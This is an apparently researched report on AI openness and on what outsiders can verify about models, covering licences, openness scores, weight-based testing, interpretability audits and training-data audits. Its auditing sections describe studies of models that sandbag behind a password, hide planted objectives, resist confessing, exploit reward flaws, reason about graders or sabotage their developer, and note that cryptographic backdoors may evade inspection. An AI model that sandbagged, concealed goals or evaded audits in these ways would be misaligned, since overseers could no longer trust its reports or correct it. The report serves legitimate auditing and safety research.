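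Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of sixteen well-known releases with downloadable weights includes the data recipe that "the OSI definition" asks for. But the ten points that Mozilla prints as that definition are the OSI's rules for software, which cover matters such as free redistribution and do not mention training data. Mozilla presumably meant the OSAID, the OSI's definition for AI, which does require information about the data. Under that definition, the finding is believable for popular models, but it depends on which sixteen Mozilla chose. Mozilla evidently knew of at least one release that would have done better, because the report's introduction praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing a model with its weights, data and training code.

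Licences alone are a poor guide to whether a developer is open-washing. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* points out that half of the ten most used models in Mozilla's report have an OSI-approved licence. This does not mean they meet the OSAID.

### Licences that are only labels

Even the licence may be missing. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let people reuse a work for almost any purpose, as long as they pass on the licence text and the copyright notice. They can pass these on only if the developer supplied both. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked how often developers supply them.

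The researchers started from models on Hugging Face that had at least one "like", traced the datasets behind them, and searched GitHub for programs that load the models. This gave them 124,278 chains, each running from a dataset through a model to an application. In 28,724 of the chains, all three were labelled with a permissive licence. These chains contained 1,015 datasets, 4,077 models and 16,408 applications. The researchers then ran a program that recognises licence texts, and counted a licence as present if the program found at least 90 per cent of its wording.

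| | Datasets | Models | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have both licence text and copyright notice | 2.3% | 3.2% | 74.2% |
| Keep the notice of the dataset or model they build on, where it had one | not applicable | 27.59% | 5.75% |

About 130 of the 4,077 permissively labelled models had everything their licences require people to pass on. The share is probably lower among permissively labelled models in general, since the sample includes only models that somebody liked and whose datasets the researchers could trace. Many other models have no licence at all, including about half of those in a survey that Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* (2025) summarises.

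Jewitt and colleagues call the practice "permissive washing" and warn that people who reuse such models may fall outside the licence and infringe copyright. In most cases, carelessness is a likelier explanation than the deceit the name suggests. Hugging Face displays a licence label based on a line the developer types at the top of the model's page, and many developers must assume that this is enough. Someone who had labelled a model "MIT" would probably also struggle to persuade a court that other people were wrong to believe the label. Still, software developers do much better. Earlier studies the researchers cite found incomplete licences in 7 to 15 per cent of packages in three large software collections.

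When a model has no licence file, people are less certain that they may share or sell what they build on it. This affects the model's openness but not its transparency, because the missing file withholds no information about how the model works or what its developer trained it on.

### What a score leaves unchecked

All four schemes start from what developers publish. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology* describes its evidence as public first-party information, meaning the developer's own releases and statements. None of the published methods involves retraining a model to check whether the data and code produce it. A developer who published a false list of datasets would get the same score as an honest one until somebody noticed.

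An honest developer can score well without establishing whether Claim A, that it did not train the model on private medical records, is true. For each kind of data, such as licensed data or public datasets, Wan and colleagues ask a company to name only its five largest sources. This was a reasonable compromise, because they had found that companies disclosed nothing when asked for everything. But a hospital's records could be the sixth largest source, and the company could earn every point without mentioning them.

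The Artificial Analysis index comes closer, because a developer must disclose all its training data to get full marks for data. But an important difference in access to data can change the total score by only a few points. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scores 83 and Olmo 3 scores 89. Artificial Analysis gives Nemotron 2 out of 3 for data access, the grade for a developer that describes all its data and shares a substantial part. Somebody looking for medical records can search all the training data that Ai2 says it used for Olmo 3, but only part of NVIDIA's.

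None of the scores directly tests claim B, that the model has no hidden behaviour. Two developers who publish the same materials get the same marks, even if one of their models writes insecure code when given a secret phrase. The Transparency Index gives points for publishing the code and prompts behind a company's risk tests, so that others can repeat them, but those tests will reveal this behaviour only if they include the phrase.

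The Transparency Index has a few indicators relevant to claim C, that a service runs the published model. One is whether the company discloses the quantization of the model it serves, meaning how far it has rounded the weights to save memory. Another is whether it provides a log of changes. A company that does both has made statements precise enough for an outsider to test, but it gets the points even if no one tests them.

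## What an outsider can learn from the weights

The scoring schemes record what a developer has published, but people who download a model's weights can also test the model themselves. Their copy never changes, and they can calculate the exact probability of any output, train the model further to see what else it can do, and examine its internal activations. All of this is relevant to claim B, that the model has no hidden behaviour.

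### Testing a copy that does not change

Anyone who has a model's weights can run as many tests as their hardware allows without the developer seeing the questions, and a sceptic can repeat those tests on an identical copy.

Governments have tested Chinese open-weight models this way. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It used a version with the weights rounded to 8 bits each, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own users. It checked its setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published test results. CAISI did not query Z.ai's service, and warned that tests there might give different results.

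Z.ai had rated GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two closed Anthropic models, but CAISI's results were less favourable. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, they scored 41.7 and 60.7. The unpublished test is probably the better guide, because developers can't have trained their models on its questions. Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

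CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most requests for help with openly malicious hacking, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks on a web browser's code. CAISI regards such results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals.

Testers can do less without the weights. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), examined Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot AI was due to publish the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's hosting setup limited them to a selection of cybersecurity tests. They estimated its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark, so the estimate has a wider margin of error than those for other models. In a simulated attack on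 a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. UK AISI's latest evaluation, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), finds that Kimi K3's successor matches a closed model from June 2026 on three new simulated networks, though neither model completed the hardest one.

In an earlier evaluation, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an older Moonshot model, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Anyone who tested it only in English would have missed this. In a report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says more generally that their behaviour can differ in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect".

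### Exact probabilities and memorised books

A chatbot usually picks each token at random, using probabilities that the model calculates. Someone with the weights can calculate how likely an answer is, while a customer who sees only the chosen tokens has to estimate this by asking the same question many times.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, used such calculations to find out how much of particular books 14 models had memorised. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

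*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

Here *p*₁ is the probability of the correct first token, and each later term is the probability of the correct next token given all the correct ones before it. The product is tiny unless the model assigns a very high probability to nearly every correct token. Even if each has a probability of 90 per cent, *p* is only about 0.5 per cent. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if *p* was at least 0.1 per cent, which requires an average of about 87 per cent per token. They repeated the calculation every ten characters to the end of the book, which gives about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*.

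Someone with the weights can compute all 50 probabilities for a passage in one pass through the model. Someone who could only sample outputs would need an average of about 1,000 attempts to see one exact copy of a passage at the threshold. Doing this for every passage in *The Great Gatsby* would take 27 million attempts.

Cooper and colleagues tested 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used as training data. For two books, the table gives the share of the text that falls within passages a model would reproduce with at least the stated probability. The developers of all three models trained them on Books3.

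| Model | Book | *p* of 1% or more | *p* of 10% or more | *p* of 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
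| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

At the 0.1 per cent threshold, the share of *Harry Potter* memorised by Llama 3.1 70B rises to about 96 per cent. The researchers gave this model the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and let it continue, adding only a chapter heading whenever it stopped at the end of a chapter. It produced almost the whole book, with a similarity to the original of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. But *Harry Potter* is an extreme case. Most of the models had memorised very little of most of the books, and even Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of random passages from Books3.

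A model might also assign a high probability to a passage it had never seen because the passage was predictable. To rule this out, the researchers tested Llama 3.1 on four books published after Meta finished collecting the model's training data. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, nothing in them reached the threshold. They also tested Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books. In one book from Books3, it had memorised only famous quotations, including some from the King James Bible, which probably appeared elsewhere in its training data.

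If a model assigns a high probability to a long and distinctive passage, that is good evidence that the passage was in its training data. A low probability is only weak evidence that the passage was absent, since Pythia's developers trained it on *Harry Potter* and it memorised less than half a per cent of the book.

### Training the model further as a test

Someone who holds the weights can also train a model a little more and see what it can do then. This helps show whether a model that does badly on a test lacks the ability or is underperforming. Researchers use the term "sandbagging" for underperformance that conceals a model's true abilities, and it matters most in tests for dangerous abilities.

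*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest at UK AISI between a team that hid sandbagging and a team that looked for it. The first team prepared five models and trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the searchers.

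The searchers spent up to 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and mistaking all three harmless models for sandbaggers. They then spent up to another 80 person-hours with the option of training the models as well. This exposed the sandbagger they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five correctly.

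Further training on a single correct answer to a test question fully restored the hidden abilities of both sandbagging models. Some harmless models also improved, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. Training on other tests, or training the models not to refuse, did not expose the sandbaggers.

Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, even if they have not detected any. With open weights, an outside tester can do the same before measuring a model's abilities. But the method requires at least one correct example of the task, so it would not help an auditor who does not know what the hidden behaviour is. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform in pursuit of some goal.

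### Reading the activity inside a model

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Anyone who runs the model from its weights can record them. A single activation rarely means much, so interpretability researchers look for patterns across the whole list.

The simplest tool is a probe, which looks for one property. To make a probe for deception, a researcher collects some texts in which the model is honest and others in which it deceives, and records the activations *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on for each. The researcher then fits a set of numbers *v* and a constant *b* so that the following score comes out high for the deceptive texts and low for the honest ones:

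score = *v*₁*h*₁ + *v*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

The probe can then score new texts. Running it takes little compute, but it detects only a property that somebody thought to look for, and it may learn some other difference between the two sets of texts it was trained on. In the UK AISI contest, probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model on many tests and worked considerably better than prompting. But double negatives also triggered them in harmless models, and the searchers found it hard to know which scores to trust.

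A sparse autoencoder does not require the researcher to choose a property in advance. It is a small second network that learns to describe activations as a combination of features, of which only a few are active at a time. One part of it turns the activations *h* into a list of feature strengths *f*, none of them below zero. Another part uses the features to produce a reconstruction, *ĥ*. Training makes the following total as small as possible:

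‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The researcher then reads the passages on which each feature is most active and names the feature. A feature that responds to passages about statutes and inspectors might be named "regulation". The name is a guess from examples, and the feature may also respond to things the researcher has not seen.

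Access to a model's weights can sometimes let researchers identify a hidden objective clearly. For *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers planted three hidden objectives in each of two models, including one to promote a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse. A sparse autoencoder produced features that were most active on passages naming the dessert. Depending on the objective and model, the leading features were on average 5 to 22 times as active on text that showed the objective as on other text. But the researchers found these features by comparing the two sets of text, so they relied on already knowing where the behaviour appeared, which an auditor of someone else's model would not know.

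Researchers use circuit tracing to try to show how features combine to produce an answer. Suppose a model correctly names Paris as the capital of the country that contains Lyon. Researchers list the features that were active, calculate how much each one contributed to features in later layers and to the final answer, and keep the strongest links. The resulting diagram might run from "Lyon" to "France" to "Paris". To check it, they can suppress the "France" feature, activate an "Italy" feature and see whether the answer changes to Rome. If it doesn't, the diagram has left out something important. Even a correct diagram explains only one answer to one prompt, and an auditor looking for a secret trigger doesn't know which prompt to trace.

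Newer tools describe activations in ordinary sentences. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains two of them. A natural language autoencoder consists of two fine-tuned copies of the model being examined. One copy turns activations into a written explanation, and the other reconstructs the activations from that explanation alone. Training brings the reconstruction closer to the original. An activation oracle is a single fine-tuned copy that answers questions about the activations, such as what instructions a hidden prompt contained.

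Developers already use these tools on their own models. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers found cases in which the model appeared to reason about a grader. Neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading, so reading them would not have revealed this. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis because Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, but they could do the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro if they had the hardware.

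The explanations can be wrong, however. They sometimes contain claims that nothing in the text or the activations supports, and *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* tries to reduce these with extra training on factual accuracy. The usual measure of quality doesn't settle the matter. It is the fraction of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures:

share explained = 1 − (squared error of the reconstruction / total variance of the activations)

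A share of 80 per cent would not mean that the tool explained 80 per cent of the model's behaviour. The missing fifth could contain the one signal that matters to an auditor. The score also depends on whether the second copy of the model can use the explanation, and a human reader might still misunderstand an explanation that the copy can use.

Explaining the activations at every token also takes a lot of computation. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied 4.7 million explanations to find out which tokens an auditor should examine. Their cases involved concealment and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a text that the model reads. On three of four datasets, explaining 5 per cent of the tokens worked nearly as well as explaining them all. Success meant getting at least one explanation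 that mentioned the threat, so somebody had to know what the threat was to recognise it.

### Contests to find a planted objective

A better test of these tools is whether they help people find something they don't already know about. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue the objective of exploiting flaws in the way its training rewarded it, and to conceal this objective when questioned. Four teams of people who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three of them found it, according to a summary in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

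If this is the contest that Goyal and colleagues cite, the team that could only query the model failed, so access seems to have made the difference. Still, four teams and one model are not much evidence, since that team may have been less skilled or less lucky than the others. Unlike the later contest at UK AISI, this one included no harmless models, so it could not show how often the teams would wrongly flag one.

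Marks and colleagues also used simple tricks that later auditors adopted, such as making the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, or removing the chat format and letting the model continue a piece of plain text. These tricks can work because a model that has learned to withhold information as a chatbot may still reveal it when writing as someone else.

People who have taken part in such a contest can't repeat it once they know the answer, so researchers have begun to use AI agents as auditors. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a follow-up by researchers at Anthropic, describes an agent that held hundreds of parallel conversations with each model and found seven of ten planted behaviours. AuditBench, by Sheshadri and colleagues, extends this approach to 56 models. They planted 14 behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, among them flattery, a subtle preference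 for Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of inventing citations. They taught each behaviour with either sample conversations that displayed it or documents that described it, then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always converse with the model it was investigating, and in most trials it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools. These are some of the average results:

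| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Summaries of tests by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with a helper model to vary the prompts | 51.6% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Making the model continue plain text, with a helper model | 58.0% |

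The three best tools did not examine the model's internal activity, and Sheshadri and colleagues class them as black-box. But the tools do require control over the exact text that enters the model, including the markers that separate the user's words from the reply. Anyone running an open-weight model has this control, while customers of many chatbot services do not. Part of the value of open weights may therefore be that they allow unusual queries.

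Tools that examined internal activity helped with some models. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and then had the milder training against confession, five such tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing particular laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 attempts without extra tools, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle. But it succeeded in 15 by choosing the first words of the reply with a helper model, a method that does not examine internal activity. On the models with the tougher training against confession, the tools that examined activations made the agent slightly less successful on average.

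The agent itself caused several of these failures. In a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder identified features about the input and output formats of programming problems. This was a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The tool meant to make models more honest made them report faults they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads. Claude Haiku 4.5 is also far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and a stronger auditor might make better use of the same clues.

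How a behaviour got into a model mattered as much as the tool. Across all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on the easiest set of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, which had learned from sample conversations and been trained more rigorously not to confess. On the hardest set, no tool improved the agent's success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. Real hidden behaviour could be even harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues planted theirs with brief additional training, which tends to leave a small, readable trace. A fault that developed during a long training run might be spread more widely through the weights.

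Auditors do much better when the model isn't hiding anything. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested the methods that Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and accused neither of the two harmless ones. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal their actions, so they conclude only that the audit would probably catch a current Claude model that was overtly trying to sabotage Anthropic.

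### Can anyone confirm that a model has no hidden behaviour?

Outsiders with the weights can disprove claim B by publishing a trigger that anyone else with the model can try, but they cannot prove it, because nobody has shown that any of these methods would find every hidden behaviour.

A search that finds nothing is still some evidence, and how much depends on how good the search is. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and that the search would find it with probability *d* if it existed. Suppose also that the search never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance that the behaviour exists falls to

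0.1(1 − *d*) / [0.1(1 − *d*) + 0.9]

Success rates from AuditBench illustrate this roughly. The benchmark's most successful combination, plain-text continuation with a helper model on the easiest models, succeeded 86.6 per cent of the time. At that rate, a clean result would lower the chance of a hidden behaviour from 10 per cent to about 1.5 per cent. At the 22.2 per cent average for the hardest models, the chance would fall only to about 8 per cent. For a real model, nobody knows *d*, because nobody knows what the hidden behaviour would be or how it got there. Sheshadri and colleagues say they can't tell which of their models most resemble the ones auditors will face.

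Large-scale testing does not solve the problem either. If a model misbehaves on a fraction *q* of prompts, the chance that *n* random prompts all miss the behaviour is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. After a million random prompts without a fault, an auditor can be 95 per cent confident that *q* is below about three in a million. This is reassuring for faults that occur at random, but a secret trigger phrase of ten unusual words might never appear by chance in ordinary use, and the person who planted it could type it at any time.

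Better tools will presumably raise the success rates. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, some models can contain hidden behaviour that no feasible inspection would find, even with access to the weights.

A developer who wants outsiders to be able to confirm a claim about a model's behaviour would do better to make it narrower. The developer could say, for example, that on a published set of 10,000 programming tasks, the model writes insecure code no more often when asked in Chinese than in English. Anyone who has the weights and can afford to run the model could check that.

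## What published training data adds

A developer who publishes a model's training data lets outsiders examine what the model learned from, but nobody can read all of it. One trillion tokens is about 750 billion English words, which would take a person about 5,700 years to read at 250 words a minute without sleep or breaks. The largest Olmicro model processed about five times as much text in pretraining. Auditors therefore search the data by computer or examine a sample, and either method can miss things.

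### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of about 5.8 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. LAION, a non-profit research organisation, released it in 2022, and developers used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched it for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Thiel compared hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from files, with lists of hashes from known abuse images. A cryptographic hash matches only an identical file, while a perceptual hash also matches resized or compressed copies. To find abuse images missing from the lists, Thiel looked for close lookalikes and used classifiers, programs that learn to recognise a type of image.

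The researchers used hashes to do this without viewing the abuse, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. They reported matches to the authorised American organisation, and its Canadian counterpart confirmed them where possible. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that the study found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outsiders validated 1,008. The validated images amount to about one link in 5.8 million, so someone browsing at random would almost certainly have missed them. There were probably more, because the researchers checked only a subset of the files, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023).

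LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023. LAION (2024) says it then compared the fingerprints of its images with 16.2 million fingerprints from two child-protection organisations and a further list from Thiel. It had computed its own fingerprints earlier that year to guard against data poisoning, so nobody had to open a suspect link. It removed 2,236 matching links. As a precaution, it also removed about 65 million pairs that had both suspicious wording and a high score from a classifier. It released the cleaned dataset on 30 August 2024. LAION's argument that its count refutes estimates of many thousands of abuse images goes too far, because lists of fingerprints can't reveal images that nobody has reported.

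Cleaning the dataset did not change the models already trained on it. The Stanford report recommended that people stop distributing such models, and the AI company Runway took Stable Diffusion 1.5 off Hugging Face, according to Global Village Space.

Thiel could not have searched a dataset that a company has not published, because the search requires the images or links to them. Child-protection organisations could check such a dataset only if the company ran the comparison or gave them access, which would be a delegated audit. Open weights would not have made the search possible, since the developers of models such as Llama also withhold their datasets. The lack of similar findings about unpublished datasets is therefore no evidence that they are cleaner.

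### Personal data in CommonPool

Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, looked for personal information in DataComp CommonPool, a successor to LAION-5B that contains 12.8 billion pairs of images and captions. In April 2025 they downloaded a random 0.1 per cent of the dataset (12.8 million pairs). They used software to extract text from the images and to flag names, addresses, card numbers and other personal details. Many flags were wrong, so they checked flagged items by hand and counted only those they could confirm.

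The researchers found credit cards, passports, driving licences and birth certificates. One photograph showed a child unconscious in a hospital bed, with a caption giving the child's full name and condition. The researchers searched a thousandth of the dataset for résumés and cover letters by keyword, which led to 3,634 images that they could still download. Of these, 805 were legible and did not look fake. They matched 168 of the 805 to people with an online presence by checking for at least three shared details, such as a job title or graduation year. From this, they estimated that the whole dataset contains between 136,000 and 200,000 documents that could be matched in the same way.

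CommonPool's makers had tried to protect people by blurring faces automatically. To test this, Hong and colleagues ran a different face detector on 100,000 random images. It found faces in 1,445 images where the original detector had found none, and the researchers confirmed that 854 of these showed human faces. Scaling up gives:

854 / 100,000 × 12.8 billion ≈ 109 million images

Their range for the whole dataset is 100 to 119 million.

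A list of links is a poor substitute for the data because the links can stop working. CommonPool, like LAION-5B, is a list of links, and 21.4 per cent of those in the sample failed, although all had worked when CommonPool's makers compiled it in 2023. In about a fifth of the failures, the website refused access. A developer who downloaded the images in 2023 could have trained a model on pictures that no auditor could retrieve two years later.

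After their audit, Hong and colleagues recommended that American state attorneys general investigate companies that use such datasets, and that legislators stop companies from treating everything they scrape as "publicly available". People can use a tool on Hugging Face to request that their data be removed from CommonPool, but they first have to know their data is there. By the time Hong and colleagues made their recommendations, users had already downloaded the DataComp datasets 2.2 million times.

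Companies often don't disclose their training data, so the researchers couldn't tell which commercial models, if any, had used CommonPool. People who want to know whether a closed dataset contains their details can try a legal request. Knowing Machines' *Can I remove my personal data from GenAI training datasets?* describes a request under California's privacy law as the most promising method, but only Californians can make one, and companies have answered inconsistently.

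People can search a public dataset themselves. Hong and colleagues mention someone who found their own medical records in LAION-5B. When this person asked for the records to be removed, one of the dataset's authors replied that the website hosting them was responsible. If a developer trained a model on all of LAION-5B, the discovery would disprove claim A, that the developer did not train the model on private medical records. An outsider would need to know which part of the dataset the developer used if it was not the whole.

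Publishing training data can also harm the people in it, because strangers can use the same search tools that help patients find their own records. Hong and colleagues also acknowledge that audits like theirs may encourage developers to disclose less for fear of legal trouble. That fear is understandable, since LAION had to withdraw a dataset because outsiders could inspect it, while companies that published nothing avoided inspection.

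### Finding test questions in the data

Outsiders can also use published training data to check whether a model was trained on the questions used to test it, a problem researchers call contamination.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built a search engine for very large collections of text and looked for questions from 24 tests. They cut each question into overlapping strings of 50 characters, starting a new string at every word, and calculated the share of strings that appeared somewhere in the collection:

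η = strings found at least once / all strings in the question

A question counted as contaminated if η was at least 80 per cent. The table gives the share of contaminated questions for six tests in two public training sets and one web crawl.

| Test | The Pile (text to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (text to 2022) | Web crawl, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, reading comprehension | 2.8% | 40.1% | 2.7% |
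| ARC-Challenge, school science | 1.4% | 32.6% | 11.9% |
| MMLU, exams in many subjects | 13.2% | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 0% | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For reading tests such as SQuAD, the researchers searched for the passage, not the questions about it, so a model that has seen the passage may still have to work out the answers. The AIME figure is three questions out of 30. But in DCLM-baseline, 82.6 per cent of the contaminated items appeared with the correct answer in the same form as in the test, so a model could have memorised those answers.

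The method used by Xu and colleagues finds only exact matches, including capitalization, so it misses questions that someone has reworded or translated. It needs few enough resources for many outsiders to use. They indexed 46 terabytes of text in 50 days on a single machine, and the index takes up less than half as much space as the text. When a developer withholds its training data, readers have to rely on the developer's own account of contamination, and the 2025 Transparency Index found that no company gave an adequate one.

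### Tracing an answer to matching documents

A search can also start from something the model wrote. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares answers from Ai2's OLMo models with their full training data. For OLMo 2 32B Instruct, that data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including the data from later training.

To make searches fast, the researchers sort every position in the training data by the text that follows it. The software can then find a phrase by repeatedly halving the list. About 42 halvings narrow 4.6 trillion positions to one.

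The tool finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the data. It keeps those with the rarest combinations of tokens, one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how many words they share with the question and answer, giving more weight to uncommon words. The main search took an average of 4.46 seconds for answers averaging 458 tokens.

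In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. OLMoTrace highlighted the phrase and showed web pages containing it, so a user could judge whether those pages were reliable. In another, the model solved a competition math problem, and a line of its calculation was already in the training data. Someone who saw only the answer might have given the model too much credit for that step.

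Word-for-word matching fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens but fell far behind a rival method, HST, on those longer than 15, because each new name broke up the matching text. *DebugLM* (2026) instead trains a model to identify which dataset its answer came from. This can work for answers too short to search for, including one set where ordinary word matching never identified the right source. But an outsider would still need the data to check whether the model had identified the right dataset, and developers would have to build in this ability during training.

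### Why a matching text is not proof of cause

Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents OLMoTrace retrieves as causes of the model's answer. If a thousand pages state when the Space Needle was built, deleting the one OLMoTrace shows would probably not change the answer, because the model could learn the date from the other 999.

A stricter test of cause is to remove a text from the training data, train the model again and see whether the answer changes. Nobody can afford to do this for each of 3.2 billion documents. Researchers instead estimate the result with influence functions, which use the following formula for the influence of a training text *z* on an answer *a*:

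influence ≈ *g*(*a*) · *H*⁻¹ · *g*(*z*)

Here *g*(*z*) lists how the penalty on *z* would change with each weight, and *g*(*a*) does the same for the answer *a*. *H* describes how the average penalty curves as the weights change together. A high result means that removing *z* should make the model worse at producing *a*. But *H* has an entry for every pair of weights, or about 10²¹ entries for a model with 32 billion weights, so researchers have to approximate it.

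In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) compared three formulas for estimating the influence of training texts with the results of actual retraining. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained others without the sentences that showed a certain feature of grammar, such as "himself" in "The boy hurt himself". This confirmed which test sentences the models could handle only because of the removed text. They did the same for facts. On average, the texts that the formulas ranked as influential were relevant, but they did not always contain the feature or fact in question. Earlier work they cite, on models with 7 and 35 billion weights, found documents supporting a fact among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases.

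This could mean that the formulas are inaccurate, or that models learn from texts that seem irrelevant. There is evidence for both. Sindlinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers removed every phrase like "a beautiful five days" from the training data, and the models still learned the construction from related ones. Even retraining gives different results from run to run. *Small edits, large models* (2026) estimated the effect of removing individual documents from a set of 72, and repeated the calculation with five random orderings because training order affects the scores.

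Knowing all the training data would not let a reader predict everything the model does. If "the patient was" appears 1,000 times in the data and "discharged" comes next in 200 of them, a model that reproduced these frequencies would give "discharged" a probability of 0.2. In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) compared such frequencies with the predictions of the Pythia models, whose training data are public. The two agreed almost perfectly for only 20 per cent of the passages tested. Izzo chose passages of different lengths and frequencies from the training data, so this figure does not apply to ordinary use, where many inputs are new.

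### Testing for texts in withheld data

When a developer withholds the training data, outsiders have to infer its contents from the model. As the tests on *Harry Potter* showed, a model that can reproduce a long and distinctive passage almost certainly saw it in training. A more general method, membership inference, tests whether a given text was in the training set even if the model can't recite it. It relies on the model usually giving a somewhat higher probability to text it has seen. But predictable text also gets a high probability, so the two are hard to tell apart.

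LiRA, one of the strongest methods for testing whether a model was trained on a text, compares the model's score on the text with the scores of many reference models, some trained on the text and some not. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) applied LiRA to models with up to a billion weights. In practical settings its AUC, the chance that a random text from the training set scores higher than a random text from outside it, stayed below 0.7. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1. An outsider would find it harder still to test a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, because training comparable reference models would cost far too much.

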